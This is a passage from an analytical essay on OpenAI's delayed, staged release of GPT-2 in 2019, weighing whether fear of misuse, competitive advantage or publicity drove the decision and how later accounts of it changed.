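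The defense that the delay gave people time to prepare is unlikely to be right, given OpenAI's own research. The company's best detector in November wasn't accurate enough to use by itself, and the company expected detection to get harder as models grew. If criminals had been eager to use GPT-2, platforms would still have struggled to stop them.

Clark has a better explanation for why little misuse followed. OpenAI had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but very few groups had comparable skill and resources. The raw weights of GPT-2 would have been little help to an ordinary spammer in February 2019, and he thinks misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made language models easy to use.

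We can't be sure that nobody misused GPT-2, because readers don't report fake articles that fool them. But investigators would be much less likely to miss many propaganda campaigns than one, so the fact that they found none is good evidence against widespread misuse but weak evidence against isolated cases.

### Did the stated reason shift?

During 2019, OpenAI's emphasis in explaining the delay shifted from preventing misuse to setting an example for other developers. The February announcement had given both reasons. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and other developers had released comparable models, which weakened the first reason. OpenAI probably changed its emphasis because it learned from these events (about 80% confidence), although its phrase "original staged release plan" made the process sound tidier than it was.

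The reason OpenAI gave in 2025 doesn't appear in its 2019 posts about GPT-2, and it suited the policy the company was defending. If the delay came from an outdated theory of AGI, people who now want similar delays seem to be relying on that theory too. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that the company gave the impression of "offering potential future justifications" for actions that might not match its past safety standards.

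That doesn't prove bad faith, since a company can get its own history wrong through carelessness. The 2025 statement may also describe the mood at OpenAI more than the reasons for one decision. Brundage isn't neutral either, since he was defending his own work. The 2019 documents are better evidence than either account because they were written before this argument began.

### Fear of misuse, competition or publicity?

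Critics have suggested two other motives for the delay: keeping an advantage over competitors and getting publicity. The release in November is strong evidence against the competitive motive. If a company worried about misuse had a 70% chance of publishing the full weights after nine quiet months, and a company guarding a commercial advantage had a 15% chance, the release favours the misuse explanation over the competitive one by almost 5 to 1.

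It is much weaker evidence against a publicity motive, because a company that wanted headlines already had them in February. OpenAI showed the model to journalists before sharing it with partners, which fits that motive. Its work with four research institutions on misuse, bias and detection fits sincere worry better, since most of it was too technical to attract much attention. Neither fact justifies a likelihood ratio much above 2 to 1, so they roughly cancel out.

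Fear of misuse and a desire for publicity are also compatible motives. OpenAI openly wanted people to discuss the dangers of language models, which required publicity. It is about 80% likely that fear of misuse was a substantial motive, but nobody outside the company can say how much the prospect of attention also influenced the decision.

### Questions the available evidence can't settle

OpenAI's internal messages from the weeks before the announcement could show whether anyone mentioned a sudden leap or discussed press coverage. Unless OpenAI or a court publishes them, people arguing about private motives can only weigh memories against public statements.

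Those messages might also contain OpenAI's own estimate of the danger, but they wouldn't be enough to fully settle whether its caution was disproportionate. That depends partly on the odds of harm that well-informed outsiders would have given in February 2019. There is no known survey of experts from that month, and anyone asked today would already know that GPT-2 turned out to be mostly harmless.

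The delayed release's effect on later developers may be the most important unknown. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the staged release of GPT-2 was controversial but that some researchers still recommended the method four years later. It also describes a similar attempt in 2022, when Stability AI offered online access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, which someone leaked after 12 days. GPT-2 may have made some developers more careful and led others to dismiss warnings from AI companies because they remembered it as a false alarm.
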